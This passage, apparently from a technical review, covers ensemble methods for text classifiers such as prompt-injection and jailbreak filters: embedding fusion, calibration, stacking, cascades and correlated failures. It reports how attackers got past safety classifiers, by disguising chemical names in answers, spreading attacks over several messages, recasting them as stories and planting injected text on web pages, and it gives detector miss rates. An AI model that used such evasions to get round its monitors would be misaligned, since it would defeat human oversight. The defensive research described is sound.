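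Not every combination helped. Another pair scored 50.4, just below its better member's 50.6, and adding two more encoders to that pair raised the score only to 50.8. A single larger encoder, mxbai, scored 52.5, more than any of the combinations. All these tests rank texts by cosine similarity, so they don't show how well a trained classifier head would do.

Averages over several tests can also mislead. *How to Embed Matters* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that joining two encoders with different strengths can raise the average score even when the pair beats the better encoder on hardly any single task. The average rises because the joined embedding keeps the stronger signal for each task. In the study by Ben Ayad and colleagues, arctic-m and bge-small together beat the better of the two on five of the six tests, so those encoders did complement each other.

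### Averages and weights

Averaging the embeddings avoids longer vectors altogether. If the sizes differ, the developer can fill the shorter embedding with zeros or project both to a common size. Averaging seems meaningless at first, because the tenth number from one encoder has nothing to do with the tenth from another. Coates and Bollegala explain why it can still work. The distance between two averaged embeddings is

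½ √(d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂ cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the differences in the two spaces. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the last term almost disappears. In 200,000 random pairs of words from each combination of word vectors, Coates and Bollegala found angles that averaged 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 6. At 90 degrees, the example pair is 0.32 apart, half the joined distance. Other distances roughly halve too, so larger weights can make up for it.

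Averaging makes the classifier apply the same weights to both encoders' embeddings, while concatenation lets it learn separate weights for each. In Coates and Bollegala's experiments, concatenation did better overall. They also found that a weak set of embeddings can do substantial harm when there is no trained classifier to give it less weight. On one test, GloVe word vectors had a correlation of 0.829 with human similarity ratings, but combining them with a much weaker set lowered it to 0.737, whether the vectors were averaged or concatenated.

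A learned projection can be trained to line up the two spaces, but it needs many labeled examples because projecting 4,096 numbers to 1,024 takes about 4.2 million weights. Giving each embedding a fixed weight is simpler. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* multiplies each embedding by the square root of its weight before joining them, and gets its best results when the strongest embedding has twice the weight of the other two.

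Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, set the weights separately for every text. Their method, UEC, treats the weights in each encoder's last layer as uncertain and estimates how far they could vary without fitting the training data much worse. This gives a variance for every number in the embedding. If s_k is the sum of these variances for encoder k, that encoder's weight in the average is

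exp(−s_k / T) / Σ exp(−s_j / T)

where T controls how strongly uncertainty counts. For two encoders with s of 0.1 and 0.3 and a T of 0.2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. UEC requires embeddings of equal size and access to the last layer, which rules out encoders that their owners offer only as online services.

Lim and colleagues combined three encoders, BGE, E5 and GTE, and measured accuracy on five classification datasets:

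| Dataset | Best of the three encoders | Plain average | UEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Swiss court judgments | 58.6% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Sentiment in poems | 53.1% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| Intent of user requests | 73.5% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Topics of tweets | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.2% |

Plain averaging was worse than the best encoder on four of the five. UEC beat the best encoder on four, though by only 0.1 points on financial news. Its results average 69.9%, compared with 67.0% for BGE alone. Lim and colleagues print an average for UEC that is one point lower than its results give.

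They tested the effect of the weights only on a search task, in which different encoders specialized in different languages. Using equal weights instead lowered the score from 59.7 to 48.5. Language is an easy case, because an encoder's uncertainty is likely to be high for a language that was rare in its training data.

UEC can reduce an encoder's influence on unfamiliar text, but it is less effective against a latent blind spot, because it calculates the variance from the vector that enters the encoder's last layer. If a harmful text has nearly the same vector there as a familiar harmless one, it also gets nearly the same variance, and the encoder keeps its full weight.

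### Word vectors and the random control

Developers joined embeddings before text encoders became common. In *Multiple Word Embeddings for Increased Diversity of Representation*, Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020) concatenated two or three sets of fixed word vectors and trained small networks on them, running each setting ten times. To test why joining helped, they replaced the second set with random vectors in one control, which made the network larger without adding information. In other controls, they kept the second set's vectors only for words the first set lacked, or only for words both sets had.

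| Input | Sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | Finding names in news (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| First set alone | 87.58 | 91.12 |
| With random vectors | 87.62 | 90.77 |
| With second set, missing words only | 87.72 | 90.73 |
| With second set, shared words only | 88.53 | 91.47 |
| With whole second set | 88.57 | 91.61 |

F1 combines precision and recall. Most of the gain came from having two different vectors for the same word, not from a larger network or vocabulary.

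The sentiment column is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first set was the worse of the two on that task. The second set alone scored 88.39, so joining them added only 0.18 points, which is within the noise. For names, the first set was the better one, and joining added 0.49 points. That gain is about twice the standard deviation between single runs, which is convincing with ten runs of each.

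Lester and colleagues also measured how often two sets of embeddings gave a word the same nearest neighbours. The largest gain came from the set whose neighbours overlapped least with those of the first set. Google News vectors had almost as little overlap but lowered the score, because they covered only 56% of the words in the training data. Fixed word vectors ignore context, so a second set can add more to them than to a modern encoder.

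### Seven language models

The test closest to a present-day text classifier is Gwak and Jung's *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (2025). They took embeddings from five generative language models and two dedicated encoders, NV-Embed-v2 and e5-large-v2, without changing the models' weights. They joined the embeddings in several ways and trained a small neural network as the classifier head. They used two datasets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and two of news agency reports, sorted into 8 topics (R8) or 52 (R52).

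| Dataset | Best single model | Best pair | Best set of three or more | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.64% | 96.44% | 96.22% | 96.10% |
| MR | 96.99% | 97.21% | 97.19% | 97.19% |
| R8 | 98.08% | 98.49% | 98.45% | 98.22% |
| R52 | 95.95% | 96.26% | 96.38% | 96.11% |

NV-Embed-v2 was the best single model throughout. The best pair of models beat every larger combination except on R52, where four models did best. Gwak and Jung suggest that additional embeddings can help more on R52 because it has 52 topics.

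The differences are tiny. SST-2 has 872 test sentences, so the best pair classified seven more of them correctly than NV-Embed-v2 did, and the four-model lead on R52 is three reports. (Gwak and Jung's text overstates most of the gains over the best single model tenfold, but their table has the right values.) The comparison also favours pairs over larger sets, because Gwak and Jung chose the best layers and the best of several joining methods for pairs, apparently by their test results, but mostly just concatenated the larger sets.

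Joining the embeddings of three generative models, LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon 3, gave lower scores than LLaMA 2's last layer alone on three of the four datasets. The size of the joined embeddings may be one reason. Joining five of the tested models gives 16,896 numbers per text, about three times the number of training examples in R8.

Choosing a better layer sometimes helped more than adding a model. Taking Qwen 2.5's embedding from layer 20 instead of its last layer, 28, raised accuracy on SST-2 from 93.35% to 94.84%. It also reduces the compute needed to run the classifier, since the layers after 20 can be skipped.

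Gwak and Jung conclude that combining models helps only if they encode different information. Two other studies support this. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that combining two ordinary embeddings from the same language model added little, while combining an ordinary embedding with one of the reversed text helped consistently. The second source of features doesn't have to be another large encoder. In *SentiFuse* (2026), a sentiment analysis study, joining features from a word list with neural embeddings worked particularly well on negation and mixed emotions.

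### Image encoders that peak early

Liu and Jiang measured what happens as the number of encoders grows. They added six frozen image encoders in a fixed order, starting with CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A learned gate combined the embeddings, and a small neural network served as the head. These are the accuracies with ten labelled images per class:

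| Encoders | Objects | Pets | Textures | Country of photo | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 85.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 61.2% |
| 2 | 80.1% | 92.9% | 72.7% | 9.9% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 9.9% | 52.7% |
| 6 | 79.9% | 93.5% | 74.2% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| Best number | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and Jiang describe this as a peak followed by a decline. On objects and pets, though, accuracy rises sharply once and then barely changes, declining by less than half a point. The larger losses are on countries and traffic signs, and they appear when the second encoder is added. The growing number of dimensions can't fully explain these losses, because adding four more encoders barely changed the result. Liu and Jiang's explanation is that an encoder can differ from the others in ways irrelevant to the task.

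More labels helped. With the full training sets, five encoders did best on every dataset except countries, where CLIP alone still won.

The choice of encoders mattered too. Liu and Jiang's selection method uses one table showing how similar each pair of examples' embeddings are and another showing which pairs share a label. At each step, it adds the encoder that brings the two tables closest together. No classifier head has to be trained, because the similarity table for concatenated embeddings is the sum of the encoders' separate tables. With 16 labelled images per class, average accuracy on traffic signs across all set sizes was 66.1% when encoders were added in this order and 57.2% when they were added in a fixed order. These experiments concatenated the embeddings without scaling them, so some of the harm from badly chosen encoders may come from differences in vector magnitude.

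The compute formula also applies to text, since it depends only on how many numbers the head receives, but the best number of encoders does not carry over from images to text. The traffic-sign result rests on 430 labelled images in 43 classes. A text filter usually has two classes and thousands of examples, which is closer to the experiments with full training sets. A newly discovered type of attack, with perhaps ten known examples, is closer to the experiments with small training sets. The image encoders also came from three different kinds of training, whereas many text encoders share a training method and even a tokenizer, so a third or fourth text encoder may add less.

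Liu and Jiang ran one test on text. They concatenated embeddings from up to six language models and trained a linear head to answer multiple-choice questions. When they added models in the order their method chose, accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 67% with one model, 75% with two and 67% with all six. But each test had only about 100 questions, so the standard error is more than four points. On science questions, the same six models scored 87% or 89% depending on the order in which they were joined, though order should make no difference.

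## Combining the decisions of several classifiers

In decision-level fusion, each encoder has its own head, and the developer combines the heads' scores or decisions. Because the heads train separately, an encoder that separates most of the training examples can't reduce the weight given to another encoder, as it can in a joined embedding. The developer can also add or remove an encoder without retraining the other heads. But each head passes on only one score per label. If a text can be recognised only by combining weak signs from two embeddings, each head may discard its half of the evidence, and no later step can recover it.

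### Averages and overconfident members

The simplest method is to average the probabilities for each label and choose the highest. *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (2017) points out that this preserves a member's support for its second choice. Suppose one member gives a message 0.50 for prompt injection, 0.45 for jailbreak and 0.05 for harmless, and another gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. If each member voted for its top label, prompt injection and harmless would tie. Averaging gives jailbreak 0.45 and the other two labels 0.275 each, so jailbreak wins although neither member ranked it first.

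Averaging only makes sense if a score means the same thing whichever member gives it. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Suppose two calibrated members each give a message 0.30 and a third gives it 0.98. The average is 0.53, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message even though two of the three scores are below the threshold. That is reasonable if 98% of the texts that the third member scores at 0.98 are harmful. If only 79% are, the third member is overconfident and should have given the message 0.79. The average would then have been 0.46, and the filter would have let the message through.

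The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides a head's total z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the T that best fits held-out labelled texts. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. In the example, 0.98 corresponds to a total of 3.89. Dividing that total by a T of 3 gives 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79.

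Averaging the totals instead of the probabilities makes overconfidence more harmful:

| | Average of probabilities | Average of totals, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third member overconfident | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| After scaling with T = 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so one member of three can add at most a third to the average. Totals have no upper limit.

Fine-tuned models are often overconfident. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained twelve encoders to sort Reddit posts into four categories, and every one needed a temperature between 1.32 and 1.52 to correct its overconfidence.

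### Calibrating the fused score

Even if each member is calibrated, their average may not be. Suppose half of all texts are harmful and two calibrated members use independent evidence. Both give a text a 0.80 probability of being harmful, which is odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, but the average is still 0.80. If both members had used the same evidence, 0.80 would be right. The correct adjustment depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps, so the developer has to measure the adjustment on the fused score.

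Boulila and colleagues did this by fitting another temperature after averaging. It was below 1 for every ensemble they examined on their own data, which means the averaged scores were underconfident. For their main ensemble it was 0.89, which with two labels would turn a fused score of 0.80 into 0.83. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.0063 to 0.0033. On a separately collected set of Reddit posts, the same ensemble was overconfident and needed a temperature of 1.50, which would turn 0.80 into 0.72. A correction fitted on one source of text can therefore move scores in the wrong direction on another.

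In a filter with two labels, temperature scaling of the fused score doesn't change how texts rank, so a developer who sets a new threshold on held-out data gets the same verdicts with or without scaling. The fused score needs its own threshold either way.

*GuardNet* shows how much the threshold can matter. Its detector averages the probabilities of three small recurrent networks with about 15 million parameters each. On 50 synthetic prompts, its F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. The 0.92 is optimistic because it is the best result from trying many thresholds on those same 50 prompts. On 200 unseen prompts, the best threshold was 0.80 and F1 was only 0.714. The published rates are consistent with half of the prompts being harmful, in which case flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667.

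Averaging did improve the ranking of the unseen prompts, raising the AUC from 0.650 for one member alone to 0.747. This is not evidence about combining encoders, though, because all three networks have the same basic design and use a tokenizer based on multilingual BERT. They differ in their training data and labels. One was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. Another sorts texts into 15 classes, and its attack score is 1 minus its score for "harmless".

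### Learned weights and stacking

Stacking replaces the plain average with a small model trained on the members' scores. For two heads, a logistic regression combiner computes

z = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + c

and learns the three numbers a₁, a₂ and c. A small a₁ reduces the influence of a first member that is weak or overconfident. Three numbers need far fewer labelled texts than the 1,153 that a head on the joined embedding had to learn in the earlier example.

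The combiner must learn from texts that the heads did not train on. A head that has memorised its training set is nearly perfect on those texts, so a combiner trained on them would give the most weight to the most overfitted head. The standard solution is to split the labelled data into, say, five parts, train the heads on four, use them to score the fifth, and rotate until every text has scores from heads that were not trained on it.

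Even a few weights can be hard to learn well. Boulila and colleagues tried giving each of three members a separate weight for each of the four categories, which leaves eight free parameters. The learned weights raised the ensemble's score by 0.005 on the data used to fit them, but on held-out data they beat the plain average in only two of five trials. The validation set had more than 22,000 posts, but only 857 of them belonged to the two smallest categories, which counted for half the score. Boulila and colleagues therefore kept the plain average.

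### Twelve encoders on mental-health posts

Their study comes closest here to directly testing decision-level fusion with different encoders. It uses 262,276 records about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, labeled mostly by the forum where a post appeared, not by any diagnosis. Of these, 149,195 are original posts. The other 113,081 are copies made by swapping in synonyms and deleting words to enlarge the three smaller categories. Schizophrenia had only 500 original posts and 34,500 altered copies.

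A random split would have made the test nearly useless. In one such split, 29.1% of the test records were near-duplicates of training records, and 50.2% shared an original post with a training record. Deleting the near-duplicates still left 30.0% of the remaining test records with a related record in the training set.

Boulila and colleagues instead split the original posts first, then assigned every copy to the same part as its original and discarded the copies in the validation and test sets. This lineage-disjoint split left 22,380 test posts, all originals, but only 75 were about schizophrenia. The dataset didn't record which post each copy came from, so they inferred it from text similarity.

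The twelve encoders are four pretrained models, each fine-tuned three times with different random seeds. Bio-ClinicalBERT was pretrained on clinical notes, MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa on mental-health posts, and RoBERTa-base on general web text. Their tokenizers also differ, since the BERT models use WordPiece and the RoBERTa models use byte-level BPE. But the clean-up lower-cased every post and deleted all characters other than letters before tokenization, so the study can't show whether a second tokenizer recovers capitals or emoji that the first one loses. The input to every model was also limited to 256 tokens.

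To predict which pairs would benefit from fusion, Boulila and colleagues defined a Complementarity Index. For one category and two encoders A and B, it is

CI = (posts only A gets right + posts only B gets right) / (posts at least one gets right)

Suppose classifier A is right on 80 of 100 posts about depression, classifier B is right on 75, and both are right on 70. Then only A is right on 10 posts, only B is right on 5, and at least one is right on 85, so the index is (10 + 5)/85 = 0.18. In the study, the index ranged from 0.02 to 0.21.

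They calculated the index on validation posts for all 66 pairs of encoders and compared it with each pair's gain on test posts, defined as the pair's F1 for the category minus the F1 of its better member. The correlation was 0.68 for suicidal ideation and 0.50 for depression, the two categories that the encoders confused most. For anxiety it was −0.20, with an uncertainty range that included zero. For schizophrenia it was 0.16, but 75 test posts are too few to measure the gains reliably. Over all four categories together, the correlation was 0.05.

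The index also failed as a way to choose an ensemble. The researchers planned to rank all 216 eligible sets of three encoders by validation score and break ties with the index, but no two sets tied exactly. When they counted near-ties as ties, using the index changed the average test score by between −0.0032 and +0.0005.

The chosen ensemble averaged MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and RoBERTa-base. These are its F1 scores next to those of the single encoder that did best on the validation set, which was one of the MentalRoBERTa models:

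| Category | Test posts | Single encoder | Three encoders | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 781 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.004 |
| Depression | 2,432 | 0.740 | 0.758 | 0.018 |
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| Suicidal ideation | 19,092 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Macro-F1 (plain average) | 22,380 | 0.823 | 0.844 | 0.021 |

Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, so the 75 schizophrenia posts account for 71% of the gain. The average gain on the three larger categories is small, at 0.008, but its uncertainty range (0.003 to 0.014) excludes zero. The ensemble corrected 345 of the single encoder's errors and made 237 new ones, a net improvement of 108 posts out of 22,380.

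The ensemble's lead also depends on which single encoder it is compared with. Another MentalRoBERTa model scored 0.838 on the test set, 0.006 below the ensemble, and that difference could be chance. A developer couldn't have known from the validation data that this model would do better, so 0.021 is a fair estimate of the practical benefit, but much of that benefit is protection against an unlucky choice of model.

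Combining different encoders raised the score roughly two to three times as much as combining models of the same encoder. Averaging the three MentalRoBERTa models gave 0.838, which is 0.006 above their mean individual score. For the three RoBERTa-base models, the gain was 0.008. Mixing one model from each of the three families gave 0.840 on average over all 27 combinations of seeds, about 0.016 above the families' mean. This supports the second premise of the redundancy argument, although the 75 schizophrenia posts affect these figures as well.

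Boulila and colleagues also examined why fusion rescued certain posts, meaning that at least one member was wrong but the ensemble was right. They used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each word contributed to a model's score. For each of 98 rescued posts with exactly one wrong member, they found the five words whose contributions differed most between the two correct members and the wrong one. Deleting these words and rerunning all three models eliminated 58% of the rescues, compared with 12% when they deleted five random words and 14% when they deleted five words that all members relied on.

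In 52 of the 57 destroyed rescues, the ensemble switched to the label that the wrong member had originally chosen, so the rescues depended on words that the members weighted differently. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the difference in weighting caused the rescues, because those words may simply have been the most informative. Deleting such words also changed 19% of the decisions on posts that all three members had classified correctly, while deleting random words changed 2%.

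### Votes among different kinds of detectors

An ensemble can also combine classifiers that work in quite different ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested this on web agents, which are programs that use a language model to browse websites for someone. An attacker can plant text on a page to make the agent do something else. The test set has 991 such texts and 2,707 harmless ones:

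| Detector | How it works | Miss rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-4o whether the text contains malicious instructions | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | Language model fine-tuned against a simulated attacker | 81.8% | 1.1% |
| PromptGuard | Small model that Meta fine-tuned as a classifier | 90.7% | 0.4% |
| Known-answer detection | Checks whether the text stops a language model from repeating a secret string | 100% | 0.1% |
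| Embedding-T | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with logistic regression | 100% | 0% |
| Any flag | All five | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| Majority | All five | 94.2% | 0% |

The any-flag ensemble caught 305 attacks, and PromptArmor alone caught 274. The 31 extra detections came with 43 extra false alarms. The majority rule caught only 58 attacks, because two of its five members caught nothing, so the other three all had to agree.

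False alarms also add up over a page. The any-flag ensemble flagged 2.5% of harmless comments, and a page of comments had 6.7 of them on average. If the errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 15.5% of such pages.

These detectors differ in method, model and training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of a different encoder. Only one of the five is an embedding model with a separate head. It failed at least partly because of a gap in its training data, which covered general prompt injections. When Liu and colleagues trained it on half of the malicious forum comments in their set, it caught 90% of the other half, so the embeddings had preserved the difference between malicious and benign comments. It still caught none of the other attacks.

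Changing the detector's input sometimes helped more than adding another text detector. All five text detectors together caught 3 of 216 texts from malicious pop-ups. GPT-4o caught 75% of the same attacks when given screenshots of the pages.

Some developers choose members so that they err on different texts. *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (2026) describes a six-member vote that sorts texts into eight psychological defence mechanisms or "no defence". Some members, the gatekeepers, choose among all nine labels, while the specialists choose only among the eight mechanisms. The team built the gatekeepers by fine-tuning a language model to generate the label. The specialists' method had scored slightly higher, but the team expected a different method to fail on different texts. The six members appear to share one base model, so they differ in training method and label set but not in encoder.

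### Cascades

All the methods so far run every member on every text. A cascade runs a cheap member first and uses a costly one only when needed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a version with two thresholds, t₁ and t₂. If the cheap member's score is p, the verdict is

- harmless if p ≤ t₁
- the costly member's verdict if t₁ < p < t₂
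- harmful if p ≥ t₂

If the lighter member uses c₁ units of compute per text, the heavier one uses c₂, and a share s of texts falls between the thresholds, the average compute per text is c₁ + s·c₂.

The first member is a probe, a small classifier that adds almost no computation because it uses the internal vectors of a language model that is already processing the text. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second member, which needs more computation, could be the same model with a prompt asking for a verdict. Passing about 8% of texts from the probe to the second member gave a lower error than either member alone, although the error bars are wide. Passing on more texts beyond the best point made the results worse.

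A cascade can beat its costly member because that member isn't better on everything. These are the miss rates for four kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Spread over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 20.7% | 42.5% |

In this case the two members share a network and a tokenizer but differ in how the classifier gets a verdict from the network.

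A cascade runs its expensive encoder only when the cheap encoder's score is borderline. The cheap encoder gives a text in its latent blind spot a confidently low score, so the expensive encoder never runs on that text. A cascade therefore handles ordinary borderline cases for less money than running both encoders in parallel, but it doesn't provide the same redundancy against blind spots.

Anthropic uses a cascade to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it developed. An early version had separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. Attackers got past it by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. The next version used an "exchange" classifier,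 which reads the prompt and the answer together. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation.

The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. This first stage can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because it passes suspicious exchanges on instead of refusing them. It used about a third as much compute as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report.

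In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the internal vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that is answering the user. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is a weighted average of both totals:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

This makes the system a cascade and an averaging ensemble at once. These are the results for the four versions, where a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

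| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the protected model. It also reports 87% fewer refusals than the original system, which refused only 0.38% of traffic. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

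The evidence for better protection is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between some rounds.

A separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts gives more evidence on which classifiers to combine. Cunningham and colleagues compared two pairs, each combined by a weighted average. One pair consisted of two external classifiers built from language models of different sizes. The other combined the larger of these with the probe. The pair with the probe let fewer attacks through, although the probe takes almost no compute, and the scores of its two classifiers were less correlated than those of the other pair.

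Both pairs combine different networks, so using a different network was not enough to make the members complementary. The probe also differs in kind because it uses the internal state of the model under attack, while an external classifier processes the conversation from scratch. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which inflates both pairs' results, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

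### Disagreement as a signal for review

Averaging the members' scores discards how much they disagree. The average is 0.5 if two members both give 0.5, and also if one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05. In the first case, the text is probably borderline. In the second, at least one encoder has probably represented it badly. A developer can send texts with strong disagreement to human reviewers, who may discover a blind spot, and add the labelled texts to the training set.

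When reviewers read every message on which the classifiers disagree, the number they read for each harmful one they find depends on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and each of two classifiers misses 10% of those and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that their misses have a correlation of 0.6 and their false alarms are independent. The classifiers then disagree on about 7 harmful messages and 196 harmless ones, so reviewers read about 203 messages to find 7 harmful ones.

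About 6 other attacks never reach the reviewers because both members let them through and so don't disagree. The method can find texts that one encoder misrepresents and another doesn't, but not texts that all of them misrepresent. The Complementarity Index has the same limit, since its numerator and denominator both exclude posts that both encoders get wrong. If A and B both failed on another 1,000 posts about depression, the index in the example would still be 0.18.

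Real ensembles do fail unanimously, as Kohli's nine language models sometimes did. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, all five detectors passed all 186 malicious texts designed to trick an agent into entering personal data without explicitly telling it to. A reviewer who read only the texts on which the detectors disagreed would have seen none of these. Checking a random sample of the messages that every member passes can reveal such failures, but slowly. In the example with 10,000 messages, a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 to find one attack.

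## Why separately trained encoders fail on the same texts

Software engineers faced this problem decades before it arose in text classification. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side and vote on each output. Voting works well only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

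### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Twenty-seven students each wrote a version alone, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

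Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so sharing a university doesn't explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

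About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students hadn't copied these mistakes from each other. The same parts of the geometry were tricky for everyone, and in a questionnaire the students named much the same parts of the task as the hardest.

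Knight and Leveson studied versions of one small program, mostly written by programmers with less than a year of work experience, and they warn that the result may not extend to other programs. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

### How independent work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how this can happen. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which we can call the difficulty of x. Now pick two of the programs at random. On a given input each fails with probability θ(x), independently of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

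P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two encoders failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the average failure probability. The variance in failure probability across inputs adds to this, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think that is unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Suppose 90% of harmful texts are easy, and a classifier misses each of them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and it misses each of those with probability 0.82. Then

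miss rate = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

both miss = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068

Each classifier misses 10% of harmful texts, and 6.8% are missed by both, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent across texts. By the joint-miss formula, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.64. The errors are correlated across texts even though neither classifier has influenced the other and their errors on any single text are independent.

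More classifiers help or don't, depending on the rule for combining them:

| Classifiers | Missed, any flag | Missed, majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 10.0% |

A majority vote barely improves on one classifier, and it gets worse with more than three members, because most members miss any given hard text. In a similar example from Eckhardt and Lee, seven versions do best. The any-flag rule keeps catching more hard texts as members are added, because each new member has an 18% chance of catching one, but it also raises more false alarms.

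Inputs don't have to be this hard for the assumption of independence to overstate the benefit of redundancy. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input defeats more than 10% of programs, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. Combining five programs cuts failures about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would allow a cut of more than a hundred thousandfold.

The result applies to programs picked at random. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs can fail on entirely separate inputs, so a developer who measures several pairs of classifiers may find one that does better than the average. Difficulty also depends on how people build the classifiers, so a text with a θ of 0.82 is hard for the usual encoders and heads but could be easy for something built differently.

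Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways all their designs could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than counting on separate designs to differ. To do the same for a text classifier, a developer has to know why some texts are hard for every encoder.

### Hard and mislabelled texts

Sometimes the fault lies in the test item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten that the fewest models got right. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. One concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, one was ambiguous, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Another model would probably have failed on these questions too.

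Some texts are harmful only in context, like the answers with disguised chemical names that got past Anthropic's early classifiers. Every encoder that reads only the answer will tend to miss the harm.

Wrong labels make independent errors look correlated. Suppose 1,000 texts carry the label "harmful", but 20 of them are really harmless. Two good classifiers both correctly let these 20 through. Each also misses 80 of the 980 harmful texts, independently, so they share six or seven of those misses. Measured against the labels, each classifier misses 10% of the texts, and the two share about 27 misses, where independence predicts 10. This gives a correlation (ρ) of 0.18.

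How much mistakes in the answer key contribute to shared errors depends on the data. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) checked the key for a set of estimation questions and flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key weren't the main reason the models erred together.

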